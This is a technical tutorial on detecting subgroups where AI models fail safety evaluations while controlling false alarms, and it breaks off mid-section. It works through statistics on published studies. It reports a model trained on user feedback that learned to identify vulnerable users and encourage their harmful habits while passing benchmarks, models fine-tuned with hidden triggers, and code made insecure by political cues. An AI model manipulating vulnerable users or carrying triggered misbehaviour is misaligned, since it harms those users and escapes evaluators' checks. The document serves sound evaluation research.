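# Finding subgroups where AI models fail safety evaluations while controlling false alarms

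## How averages hide failures and searches invent them

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves when a prompt invites harmful output or a situation leaves room for it. The evaluator collects a set of prompts, records the model's responses and applies a scoring rule that labels each response as acceptable or a failure. Depending on the test, a failure may be a recipe for a poison, an insult aimed at an ethnic group or a program with a security hole. In large evaluations, a second language model or a classifier, called the judge, usually applies the rule. The failure rate is the share of responses labeled as failures, and a summary of an evaluation often gives a single failure rate for the whole model.

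That single figure doesn't show how the failures are spread. A slice, or subgroup, is a set of evaluation examples that share a stated property of the prompt, the user or the context, such as being written in Swahili or coming from a user who mentions a chronic illness. If a model fails on 5 of 500 prompts, its overall failure rate is 1%. But if four of those failures fall among the 20 prompts in which the user mentions being a teenager, the model fails on 20% of those prompts and about 0.2% of the rest.

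The obvious remedy is to compute the failure rate of every slice that the data allow, but small slices can have high failure rates by chance. A handful of properties (language, topic, tone, the user's age) combine into thousands of candidates, the slices that a search considers whether or not it reports them. If a model has no weak spot and fails at random on 1% of prompts, and we sort its responses into a thousand slices of 20, about 17 slices on average will contain two or more failures. Chance alone gives these slices failure rates at least ten times the model's usual rate.

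Two statistical terms help separate the teenagers from the 17. The null hypothesis is the assumption that a slice's failure rate is no higher than the reference rate, here 1%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Four failures in 20 give a p-value of about 0.00004, and two failures in 20 give about 0.017. Both are below the customary cutoff of 0.05. But a p-value of 0.017 means that about one in sixty harmless slices would have two or more failures by chance, and this search covered a thousand slices.

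Researchers usually control one of two error rates. The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability that a search reports at least one false finding. With 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real failures, it is 64%. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to control the FWER, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests before comparing it with the cutoff. After multiplication by 1,000, the p-value for the four failures among teenagers is about 0.04, which is still below 0.05, but the p-values for the slices with two failures are not. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among those reported, so an evaluator who holds it at 5% and reports 40 slices can expect roughly two of them to be wrong. A public accusation that a model endangers one group calls for FWER control, which is stricter, while FDR control is enough for a list of leads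 that engineers will check.

Stricter thresholds reduce power, the probability that a procedure detects a real failure of a given size. A slice that truly fails 20% of the time will show at least two failures in 20 responses with probability 93%, but at least four with probability only 59%. Correcting for a thousand tests raises the threshold from two failures to four, so it misses about four in ten such slices. A holdout set, a group of examples kept out of the search and used only to check its findings, recovers some of the lost power, because one slice tested on fresh examples needs no correction for the other 999.

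### Failures that concentrate in one group

This matters mainly because models can fail unevenly, and the clearest evidence of that comes from training experiments. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and trained it further on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model answered users, another language model predicted their ratings, and training pushed the model towards the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth.

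In one setting, which resembled therapy, users described trouble with gambling, drinking, theft or violence. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement of the harmful habit, and the model received notes with hints that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful habits, while still treating the other 98% appropriately. Williams and colleagues then tested the model trained with 2% vulnerable users on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Its scores did not differ from those before training.

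The users were language models, and the researchers decided in advance that there would be a vulnerable minority and that background notes would reveal who was in it. They report that the effect persists when the notes no longer call anyone gullible. So the experiment doesn't show how often deployed chatbots do this. It does show that ordinary optimization for approval can cause a severe failure for 2% of users, without an attacker and without showing up in the benchmarks the team tried.

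More recent work finds the same pattern in larger models. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave misaligned answers to generic questions 0% of the time, but the rate was 4.3% when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry and 8.7% when the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. The gap was much wider in a second experiment, in which the team fine-tuned models on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat data. Without a system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes the user's request), the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. With a system prompt that asked for answers in the form of a Python string, it rose to 22.3% and 31.2%.

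Dubiński and colleagues planted the trigger themselves, so they knew where to look. Their sea-themed figures come from a few questions they selected for display from a set of eight. An evaluator who has never seen the training data has to find the trigger without being told about it.

Evidence from unaltered models is messier. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and finance advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary users at low, medium and high vulnerability, with details such as debt, isolation or chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 model scored each response for safety on a seven-point scale, once without the user's profile and once with it. When the profile was included, scores for identical responses fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for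 highly vulnerable users, but stayed level or rose for users of low vulnerability.

A property of the user defines this slice, and it may not appear in the prompt, so an evaluation that stores only prompts and responses cannot recover it. When Kempermann and colleagues added five facts about the user to the prompt, as if the user had volunteered them, the score for highly vulnerable users rose slightly to almost 4. That was still about a point below the score from a judge that did not see the user's profile. They describe the work as exploratory. They used three profiles per vulnerability level in each theme and did not check the judge against human experts. A judge that reads a list of hardships may mark a response down partly because the list is there. The direction of the effect held across three models and two subjects, so it is more trustworthy than the two-point size.

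Large audits, by contrast, have plenty of data in each slice, but their slices are fairly crude. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks, including ToxiGen, which has about 250,000 statements, half of them toxic, about 13 demographic groups. They measured harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts that drew unsafe output, and over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that the model declined. Airavata, an Indian model, complied harmfully with 4.22% of toxic prompts overall and 8.99% of those about people with mental disabilities. That slice has roughly 9,000 toxic prompts, so chance cannot account for the difference.

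Hasan and Biswas's table of subgroup rates does not support their broader conclusion that models in general protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Airavata is the only model in which a disability group is clearly the worst protected. In the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the rate was highest for prompts about Jewish people (0.59%) and lowest for prompts about mental disability (0.05%). For Jais and Silma, two Middle Eastern models with comparatively high rates, the worst-protected group was women. The 8.99% rate is the highest of more than 270 combinations of model and group, so it is a poor basis for a claim about the others.

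Small differences in that table are also unreliable because the two judges' scores for harmful compliance were only weakly correlated (0.356). For Llama-3.1-8B, the overall rate was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other, so a gap of a tenth of a percentage point between groups means little. The judges' scores for refusals were almost perfectly correlated (0.990), which makes one of the audit's less dramatic subgroup results one of its firmest. Llama-3.1-8B declined 16.32% of harmless prompts about Jewish people, against 8.61% of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall.

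A group may also look worse in a benchmark because its prompts are harder. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, ruled out this explanation by writing 800 harmful requests as templates and inserting each of 41 group names, so that only the name changed. They tested three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Among nationalities, requests aimed at Mexicans were among the three most often refused in every model, while those aimed at Americans, Canadians and the French were consistently among the least refused. However, the differences between genders in GPT-4o were not statistically significant (p = 0.087).

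### What a few prompts can conjure up

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, ran into the reverse problem while screening 46 models for political censorship. The screen paired questions that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive with parallel questions about Western events, such as Tiananmen with Kent State, and measured how much more often a model censored the first kind. With 8 prompts of each kind, many models showed large gaps, including models from outside China. Most of these gaps disappeared with 32 prompts of each kind.

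| Model | Gap with 8 prompts (percentage points) | Gap with 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | +88 | +9 |
| DeepSeek v3-0324 | +75 | −3 |
| MiniMax | +61 | 0 |
| Baidu ERNIE | −50 | +74 |

The candidates here were whole models, but the arithmetic is the same as for slices because there were dozens of comparisons, each based on a handful of responses. The last row shows that a small sample can hide a real failure as easily as it can produce a false one. In the first screen, ERNIE seemed to censor Western topics more than Chinese ones, and in the second it tied for the strongest censorship of Chinese topics among the 38 models with usable data.

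Frank attributes the early gaps to noise, since with 8 prompts one changed answer moves a rate by 12.5 points. Noise surely explains part of the gaps, but chance would not readily produce a swing as large as Kimi-K2's 79 points, even across 46 models. This suggests that the first prompts also differed in kind from the later set. More data corrects for that difference only if the evaluator draws the extra prompts from the whole range of cases the claim covers.

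### CrowdStrike's 121 configurations

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) contains enough detail to work through the problem with real numbers. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January of that year. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and varied the line of the system prompt that told the model whom it was coding for. The line could name a kind of client, such as a financial institution, and include a politically charged reference, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs". The researchers sent each task to the model five times under each of 121 configurations of this line, for 250 responses per configuration and 30,250 in all. A judge rated how vulnerable each program was. On 85 responses that a person had also rated, it identified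 vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

With no added description, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. When the system prompt placed the work in an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. None of the descriptions was relevant to the coding tasks, so on the face of it the rate should not have changed.

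Suppose the underlying failure rate had not moved, and every response under every configuration failed independently with a probability of 19%. Each configuration would then produce 47.5 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 6.2. Testing all 121 configurations at the 0.05 level would yield about 6 "significant" ones by chance (0.05 × 121 = 6.05, or slightly fewer because failure counts are whole numbers). The probability of getting at least one would be above 99%. The worst configuration would have about 64 failures on average, a rate of 25.6%.

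So the number to explain is the distance between 25.6% and 27.2%, which is four failures. A rate of 27.2% corresponds to 68 failures in 250, and under the same assumptions the binomial distribution gives the probability of 68 or more as

$$P(X \ge 68) = \sum_{k=68}^{250} \binom{250}{k}\, 0.19^{k}\, 0.81^{250-k} \approx 0.001.$$

That would be strong evidence for a single configuration chosen in advance, but multiplying the probability by the 121 descriptions searched gives 0.12. If none of the descriptions had any effect, the search would still find one with a result at least this bad about one time in nine.

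The calculation treats the 19% baseline as more certain than it is. The empty description appears to be one of the 121 configurations, so its rate would also come from 250 responses, 47 or 48 of them failures. Comparing 68 in 250 with 47 or 48 in 250 gives a one-sided p-value of roughly 0.015 to 0.02 before any correction, and multiplying that by 121 takes it past 1. The calculation also makes the result look stronger than it is by ignoring the judge's mistakes and the similarity between the five answers to each task, which means 250 responses provide less information than answers to 250 separate tasks would. A rate selected because it is high also tends to overstate the true rate.

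A better comparison than the overall baseline is the same industrial control system with no mention of Tibet. CrowdStrike's post does not give that rate. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which covers figures the company gave to the Washington Post, reports that code for an industrial control system was flawed 22.8% of the time with no political reference. Both sources give a refusal rate of 45% for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, so they probably describe the same data. If they do, mentioning Tibet accounts for the increase from 57 failures to 68, and the p-value for that increase alone is between 0.1 and 0.2.

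Uren (2025) raised a similar suspicion without the arithmetic in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, an edition of a security newsletter that Lawfare carries. Uren called the finding genuinely concerning but felt CrowdStrike "might be cherry-picking particularly egregious results". CrowdStrike's post gives a rate for one very specific scenario but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other scenarios involving Tibet, and Uren assumed those results were not as bad.

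CrowdStrike's case is stronger than its example. The company reports that several modifiers produced statistically significant deviations from the baseline, and names Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. Anyone testing a Chinese model for political side effects would have chosen these terms before collecting any data, and a hypothesis fixed in advance needs less correction. Six of the references in the study concern Chinese political sensitivities, and they seem to account for 72 of the 121 configurations. Multiplying by 72 instead of 121 brings the Tibet figure to 0.07.

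Pooling all the configurations that share a political reference would do much more. The published list of modifiers gives 121 configurations if each political reference appeared with 12 different clients and 13 named organizations appeared without any reference. Each reference would then have about 3,000 responses, which could be compared with another 3,000 from the same 12 clients without a reference. With samples that large, a rise from 19% to 22% would be about three standard errors from zero, again treating responses as independent. Testing all the configurations that mention Tibet together would also avoid picking out the worst one. CrowdStrike must have these pooled rates, but the post does not publish them, and it does not describe the significance test or any correction for the number of comparisons.

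Chance cannot plausibly explain one result in the press figures. Tom's Hardware reports a flaw rate of 42.1% for an industrial control system run by the Islamic State. The model refused 61% of requests made on that group's behalf, so perhaps only about 100 programs were scored, but even then the rate is far above what 121 null configurations would produce. This result supports the general claim that the description of the client can affect the security of the code. It is weaker evidence for the political explanation, because many countries besides China ban the Islamic State and a model trained elsewhere might also treat a terrorist group's requests differently. The tasks the model agreed to do may also have differed from those it refused.

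Outside attempts to settle the matter have been inconclusive. In the LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reported a replication that did not find the effect, but cautioned that the method might be to blame. A commenter on *gersonkroiz's shortform* examined the data and observed that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 85% of the time without any trigger words. A rate that high leaves little room for a trigger to increase it. It is also more than four times CrowdStrike's baseline for the same model, a difference probably due more to the tasks and the scoring rule than to the model.

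## Preparing the data, the failure labels and the sample size

Before looking at failures by slice, an evaluator needs to settle the reference rate, the smallest slice to consider, the smallest difference worth reporting and the list of candidate slices. After finding an alarming slice, an evaluator could easily adjust any of these, even in good faith.

The reference rate is the failure rate that a slice has to exceed. It can be the overall rate for the evaluation, the rate of the slice's complement (all the examples outside it), or a fixed tolerance, such as 2%, that the evaluator would accept for any group. The overall rate is convenient because it is the same for every slice, but it includes the slice itself. If half the examples belong to a slice that fails 6% of the time and the other half fail 2% of the time, the slice is two points above the overall rate of 4% but four points above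 its complement. For small slices, the overall and complement rates are nearly the same. A fixed tolerance is useful for checking whether a slice fails too often, regardless of how the other slices do. If a model fails on 10% of the examples in every slice, no slice is worse than its complement, but all of them exceed a 2% tolerance.

When a slice is very small, finding no failures is only weak evidence that its failure rate is low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard bound to this problem. After zero failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. This bound is 0.57% for the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, but 14% for a slice of 20 prompts.

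In very large slices, by contrast, a test can detect differences that few people would act on. With 9,000 responses, about as many as in the slices of Hasan and Biswas's audit, it would usually distinguish a failure rate of 2.4% from one of 2%. So the plan should name the minimum difference worth acting on, and Kaur asks evaluators to do this before they see the data.

The candidates can be listed individually or defined by a rule, such as "every pair of language and topic with at least 100 responses". Either way, a reader can count them and work out the correction. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) followed this practice when testing whether models refuse harmful requests less often depending on which part of the request is in Chinese or Spanish. The researchers used a pilot to choose six comparisons and recorded them before collecting the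 main data. Three had p-values between 0.013 and 0.021, which would have looked like findings on their own, but correcting for six tests raised all three to 0.065.

The plan also needs a rule for missing labels, because labels tend to go missing in the slices that matter. Before the main test, the same team had a judge check whether each translated prompt kept its meaning, and the judge sometimes returned no verdict. Of 17 requests about chemical and biological harm that reached this check, 14 dropped out, with 105 missing verdicts among them. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, one judge's safety filter refused a disproportionate share of the cases that contained violations. If an evaluator drops the missing labels, the failure rate of such a slice will look lower than it is.

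### Responses that are not independent

CrowdStrike's 250 responses per configuration were five answers to each of 50 tasks. Answers to the same task tend to succeed or fail together, because they share whatever makes it easy or hard. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect,

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\,r, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{D},$$

where m is the number of responses per task and r is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, D is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate, and the average cluster size is a reasonable stand-in for m when clusters differ in size. With five samples per task and a correlation of 0.5, D is 3, so the 250 responses are worth about 83 independent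 ones.

The correlation may be higher than 0.5. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found a median correlation of 0.744, with a range from 0.59 to 0.95. In about 80% of cases, a model either solved a problem on all five runs or failed on all five. At 0.744, the 250 responses would provide only as much information as 63 independent ones. These were coding tasks at a fairly low temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), so results from safety tests at higher temperatures may vary more between runs.

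Paraphrases, translations and prompts built from one template form clusters for the same reason. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, each underlying rule produced about 45 questions on average, and the correlation within a rule was about 0.9. The design effect was about 40, which left the equivalent of roughly 130 independent questions and widened the 95% interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points. An attacker who adapts each prompt to the last reply creates an even tighter cluster, and Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

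Reports can also mix up the units. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives a failure rate per prompt. But users receive responses, and readers can't work out the rate per response because Anthropic didn't report in the card how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

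How much the clustering matters depends on whether a claim concerns only the prompts in a benchmark or the wider population of similar prompts, a distinction made by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An interval that treats every run as independent is wrong for both. In the coding study by Zhou and colleagues, it was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems tested. Safety claims nearly always concern new prompts. For new problems in that study, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval by at most 23% compared with a single run of each, so most of a budget should go on more prompts. Two or three repeats in a pilot are still worthwhile, because r is impossible to estimate without them.

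The simplest remedy is to calculate the share of each prompt's responses that failed, then analyze those shares instead of individual responses. If every slice contains the same prompts and only the description of the user changes, the evaluator can also compare each prompt's share across slices, which cancels out the prompt's difficulty.

### Keeping near-duplicates on one side of the split

A holdout set checks a finding properly only if its examples aren't near-copies of those in the discovery set. Suppose a model fails on ten paraphrases of one prompt because of an odd phrase they share. A random split puts about five in the discovery set, where the search finds them, and five in the holdout set, which then seems to confirm a general weakness. Kim, Gu and colleagues varied the numbers in school mathematics problems and found that failures can be narrow. On one template, certain values,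 such as those that required multiplying 35 by 43, accounted for about 82% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures. If those values appeared in both sets, an evaluator might mistake trouble with a few multiplications for a weakness in word problems.

Existing safety datasets contain many such duplicates. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of AdvBench's prompts are near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

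The evaluator should therefore split the data by prompt family. Each example is labelled with its source prompt or template, so all paraphrases, translations and repeated samples of a prompt share its label. The evaluator then runs a similarity search to find near-duplicates with no recorded link, and merges their families. Each family is randomly assigned as a whole to one of the two sets. The evaluator does this separately within known categories, such as language and topic, so that both sets cover each category.

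A similarity threshold that is too strict leaves duplicates on both sides of the split, while one that is too loose merges chains of similar prompts into a few giant families, leaving little to divide at random. Whatever the threshold, the holdout labels are not examined until the search is over, and anything that learns from labels, including adjustments to the judge's instructions, uses only the discovery set.

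### A judge that errs more in one slice

Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of true failures that it labels as failures, and f its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable responses that it labels as failures. If the true failure rate is θ, the apparent rate is

$$p = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta).$$

Suppose the true failure rate is 2% in every slice and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9. In a slice where the judge's false-positive rate is 1%, the apparent failure rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98, or about 2.8%. In a slice where it is 5%, the apparent rate is about 6.7%. The model seems to fail more than twice as often in the second slice, and collecting more responses will only make this false difference more statistically significant. Error rates that are the same in every slice can't create a difference, but they do shrink a true one, multiplying it by s − f (the sensitivity minus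 the false-positive rate).

Judges do seem to err unevenly. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same responses and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On whether English responses were safe, agreement was 0.60 for requests about violence and similar harms. It was −0.04 for a group that combined advice in regulated fields such as finance with automated decisions about people. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, stood out by marking most responses in this second group unsafe. The judges can't all have been right, but the study has no human labels to show which were. *JuICE* (2026), which tests judges on cultural mistakes, finds that they notice surface errors more readily than errors that take local knowledge to recognize. Sensitivity may therefore be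 lower for some countries than for others.

Zhou and colleagues' multilingual study gives some evidence that changing the judge affects comparisons less than absolute rates. In its pilot, a change of judge raised the rate of unsafe responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash from 6.4% to 17.4%, so the model would have met a fixed tolerance of 10% under the first judge but not the second. A difference between two kinds of prompt changed less, from 11.5 to 9.9 points. Two people later labeled 185 responses from the main study. The primary judge had wrongly flagged six of these as unsafe and missed one. The agreement statistics imply that about 15 were truly unsafe, so the judge's false-positive rate was roughly 3.5%. The sample included only five or six responses from each combination of model and prompt type, too few to tell whether that rate varied among them.

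When s and f are known, solving the equation for θ removes the bias:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f}.$$

For the second slice, (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) gives the true 2%. The correction must use each slice's own error rates. Using an average false-positive rate of 3% for both slices would put the first slightly below zero and the second at 4.3%, widening the false gap from 3.9 points to 4.5. The formula also becomes unstable when s is barely larger than f, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). For a test against a tolerance, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) reverses the formula to convert the tolerance into an apparent rate. A 2% tolerance would become 2.8% in the first slice and 6.7% in the second.

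In practice, people have to estimate s and f by labeling some of the responses themselves. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. In the notation used here, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s-f)^2},$$

where n is the number of responses that the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers that people labeled as acceptable and as failures. When failures are rare, θ² is tiny, so nearly all the human labels should go to acceptable responses. To estimate a true rate of 2% to within two percentage points, an evaluator needs about 115 of these in a slice where f is 1% and about 600 where f is 5%, even if the judge has scored an unlimited number of responses.

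For that second figure, people could reach the same precision with about 190 labels by labeling a random sample of the slice and ignoring the judge. For a failure rate of 2%, the correction stops being worthwhile once the judge's false-positive rate passes about 1.6%. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a trusted label cost about 16 times as much as a judge's score, so buying hundreds of labels for each of a thousand candidates would be too expensive.

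For slices of a few hundred responses, having people read everything the judge flagged takes less work. A slice of 273 responses with an apparent rate of 6.7% has about 18 to read. After the readers discard the false alarms, both slices in the example show 1.8%, and the only remaining error comes from failures the judge missed. A random sample of unflagged responses gives a rough check on those. The readers should treat the reference group the same way, without knowing which slice a response comes from.

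Repeated ratings from the same judge are a poor substitute for independent ratings. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

### How many responses a slice needs

Suppose the reference rate is a known 2% and the evaluator wants to detect a slice that truly fails 6% of the time. The usual normal approximation for the number of independent responses is

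$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2,$$

where p₀ is 0.02, p₁ is 0.06, and z_α and z_β are the points of the normal distribution that correspond to the significance level and the power. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84. At a one-sided level of 0.05, z_α is 1.645 and the formula gives 116 responses. A Bonferroni correction for 100 candidates lowers the level to 0.0005 and raises z_α to 3.29, and the answer becomes 273. A hundred times as many tests thus cost less than three times as many responses per slice.

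Both answers are too low, because a count of rare failures doesn't follow the normal curve closely. The exact binomial distribution gives these figures:

| One-sided level | Size by the normal formula | Failures needed to reject at that size | Exact power at that size | Smallest size with exact power of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 116 | 6 | 70% | 131 |
| 0.0005 | 273 | 15 | 67% | 356 |

Power also changes in jumps as the sample size grows. With 131 responses, six failures are enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. With 132, six failures give a p-value just over 0.05, so the threshold rises to seven and the power falls to 68%. An evaluator should therefore check the exact power at each slice's actual size.

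These sizes assume that responses are independent and that the reference rate is known without error. With five samples per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect triples the requirement from 131 to 393 responses, or about 79 prompts sampled five times each. This is a rough guide. For the final analysis, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own failure probability. If the evaluator has to estimate the reference rate from a comparison group no larger than the slice, the normal formula gives about 296 responses in each group at the 0.05 level. The increase in sample size is usually smaller because the complement is much larger than the slice.

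In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) divided their main safety test into three categories of 126, 125 and 100 items. These were large enough for their purpose because the average failure rate was about 30% or more in each category. Slices of this size would be almost large enough for a single planned test of a 6% failure rate against 2%. But in a search at the 0.0005 significance level, a slice of 125 items needs a true failure rate of about 10% for 80% power.

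The size of the holdout set must be calculated separately. If a slice makes up 5% of the prompts, the holdout set must contain about 2,600 prompts to include 131 from that slice, unless the evaluator writes more prompts for it. As failures get rarer, the required sample size quickly becomes impractical. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million responses.

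### Borrowing strength across small slices

Many slices will be too small for any of this. A mixed model treats them as members of one population, so that each slice's estimate draws on the others. In its simplest form,

$$\log\frac{\theta_j}{1-\theta_j} = \mu + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim N(0, \sigma^2),$$

where θ_j is the failure rate of slice j, μ sets the typical rate and σ describes how much slices vary. The data determine all of these together. A second term of the same kind can give each prompt its own difficulty, which deals with repeated samples.

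*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, used mixed models to analyze the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. For performance on new questions, the mixed models gave narrower intervals than simpler methods but required more assumptions. They also separated the variance between questions from the variance within them. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two reasoning tasks on which the language models averaged about 83%. Performance varied more from question to question on the task about simple tables, while the language models were less consistent when they answered the same question again on the formal logic task. An evaluator can use this split to decide whether to add more prompts or repeat each prompt more times. But the three benchmarks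 measured knowledge and reasoning, and a safety failure that occurs 2% of the time gives a mixed model much less information.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, use a Bayesian model that nests questions within subdomains and subdomains within domains. They recommend this approach for groups with fewer than 20 data points. They also tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 multistep tasks for AI agents, where models tended to pass or fail all ten attempts at a task. A beta-binomial model fit those results better than an ordinary binomial one, as expected when repeated runs are highly correlated.

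Pooling pulls each slice's estimate towards the average, most strongly for small slices. This effect is called shrinkage. For example, an evaluation might have an overall failure rate of 1%, but four failures among the 20 prompts from users who mention being teenagers. If true rates in the other slices appear to vary around 1% with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, a simple version of the calculation treats this as equivalent to 100 earlier responses with one failure. The pooled estimate is then (4 + 1) / (20 + 100), or 4.2%, down from 20%. A slice with 20 failures in 400 gets the same estimate, down from 5%.

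If the four failures were mostly luck, 4.2% is a much better estimate than 20%. But if the model does fail one in five teenagers, pooling has hidden most of the problem. The more ordinary slices the evaluation contains, the smaller the estimate of σ and the more pooling shrinks the one exception towards the mean. Standard hospital mortality models also pull the figures for small hospitals towards the overall mean, as *Ranking hospitals when performance and risk factors are correlated* describes. *Fixed Effects Modelling for Provider Mortality Outcomes* warns that this reduces the visible variation in performance. It proposes a separate estimate for each hospital instead, which requires enough data from every one.

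Luettgau and colleagues say their approach needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Shrinkage suppresses many chance findings, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the FWER or the FDR, and its protection depends on the assumed distribution of slice rates. Their example settings would suit a safety search badly, because they put the spread between subdomains at around 0.1 on the log-odds scale, while the gap between failure rates of 2% and 6% is 1.14. Thousands of answers per benchmark easily outweigh such an assumption, but 20 responses in a slice can't.

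It is safer to test the raw counts and use the pooled rates to judge effect size. Four failures in 20 are very unlikely if the true rate is 1%, regardless of a mixed model's estimate. Even the pooled calculation gives a 91% probability that the teenagers' true rate is above 2%, which the 4.2% estimate alone doesn't show.

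## Proposing subgroups that nobody has labelled

Tests and mixed models both require a list of slices. An evaluator can build one from a dataset's fields, such as language, topic or the user's age. But few datasets have a field for prompts about fishing, one of the subjects that triggered failures in Dubiński and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o. Slice-discovery algorithms propose high-failure slices that have no existing labels.

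The groups the algorithm proposes are only candidates. It picks them because they contain many failures, so they will have high failure rates in the data it searched even if the model has no weak spot.

### Searching combinations of stored attributes

The simplest searches need a table with one row per prompt and one column per attribute. A slice is the set of prompts that match a rule, such as "the language is Swahili and the topic is medicine". The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of attributes. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) point out in *Divisi* that 100 attributes with two values each give more than 1.3 million rules of up to three conditions.

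Slice Finder, which Chung and colleagues published in 2019, arranges the rules in a lattice that links each rule to the longer rules made by adding one condition. The search starts with single conditions and extends a rule only if its slice doesn't yet differ enough from the rest of the data, so it favors short, broad rules. Slice Finder limits false findings with alpha-investing, a procedure for tests run one after another.

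SliceLine (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) scores slices on both error and size, and skips rules that cannot score well. It can do this because adding a condition to a rule can only remove examples from its slice. Suppose an evaluator wants slices with at least 100 responses and a failure rate of at least 6%. If "Swahili and medicine" has 80 responses, adding conditions cannot bring it to 100. If "Swahili and law" has 900 responses but only five failures, a narrower slice with at least 100 responses can have a failure rate of at most 5%. The search can skip both rules and all their extensions without missing any slice that qualifies.

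Pruning saves computing time, but it doesn't always reduce the correction for multiple tests. The correction can leave out slices dropped for their size, because size doesn't depend on which responses failed, but it still has to count slices dropped for having too few failures, because the search used their results to drop them.

Divisi, the tool that Sivaraman and colleagues built, saves more time by sampling. By default it draws 100 rows and considers only rules that fit at least one of them. For each row, it scores every single condition that the row meets, keeps the best 50, tries adding each other condition that the row meets, and repeats this up to three conditions. If a slice makes up a share q of the data, the probability that n sampled rows include at least one of its members is

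$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

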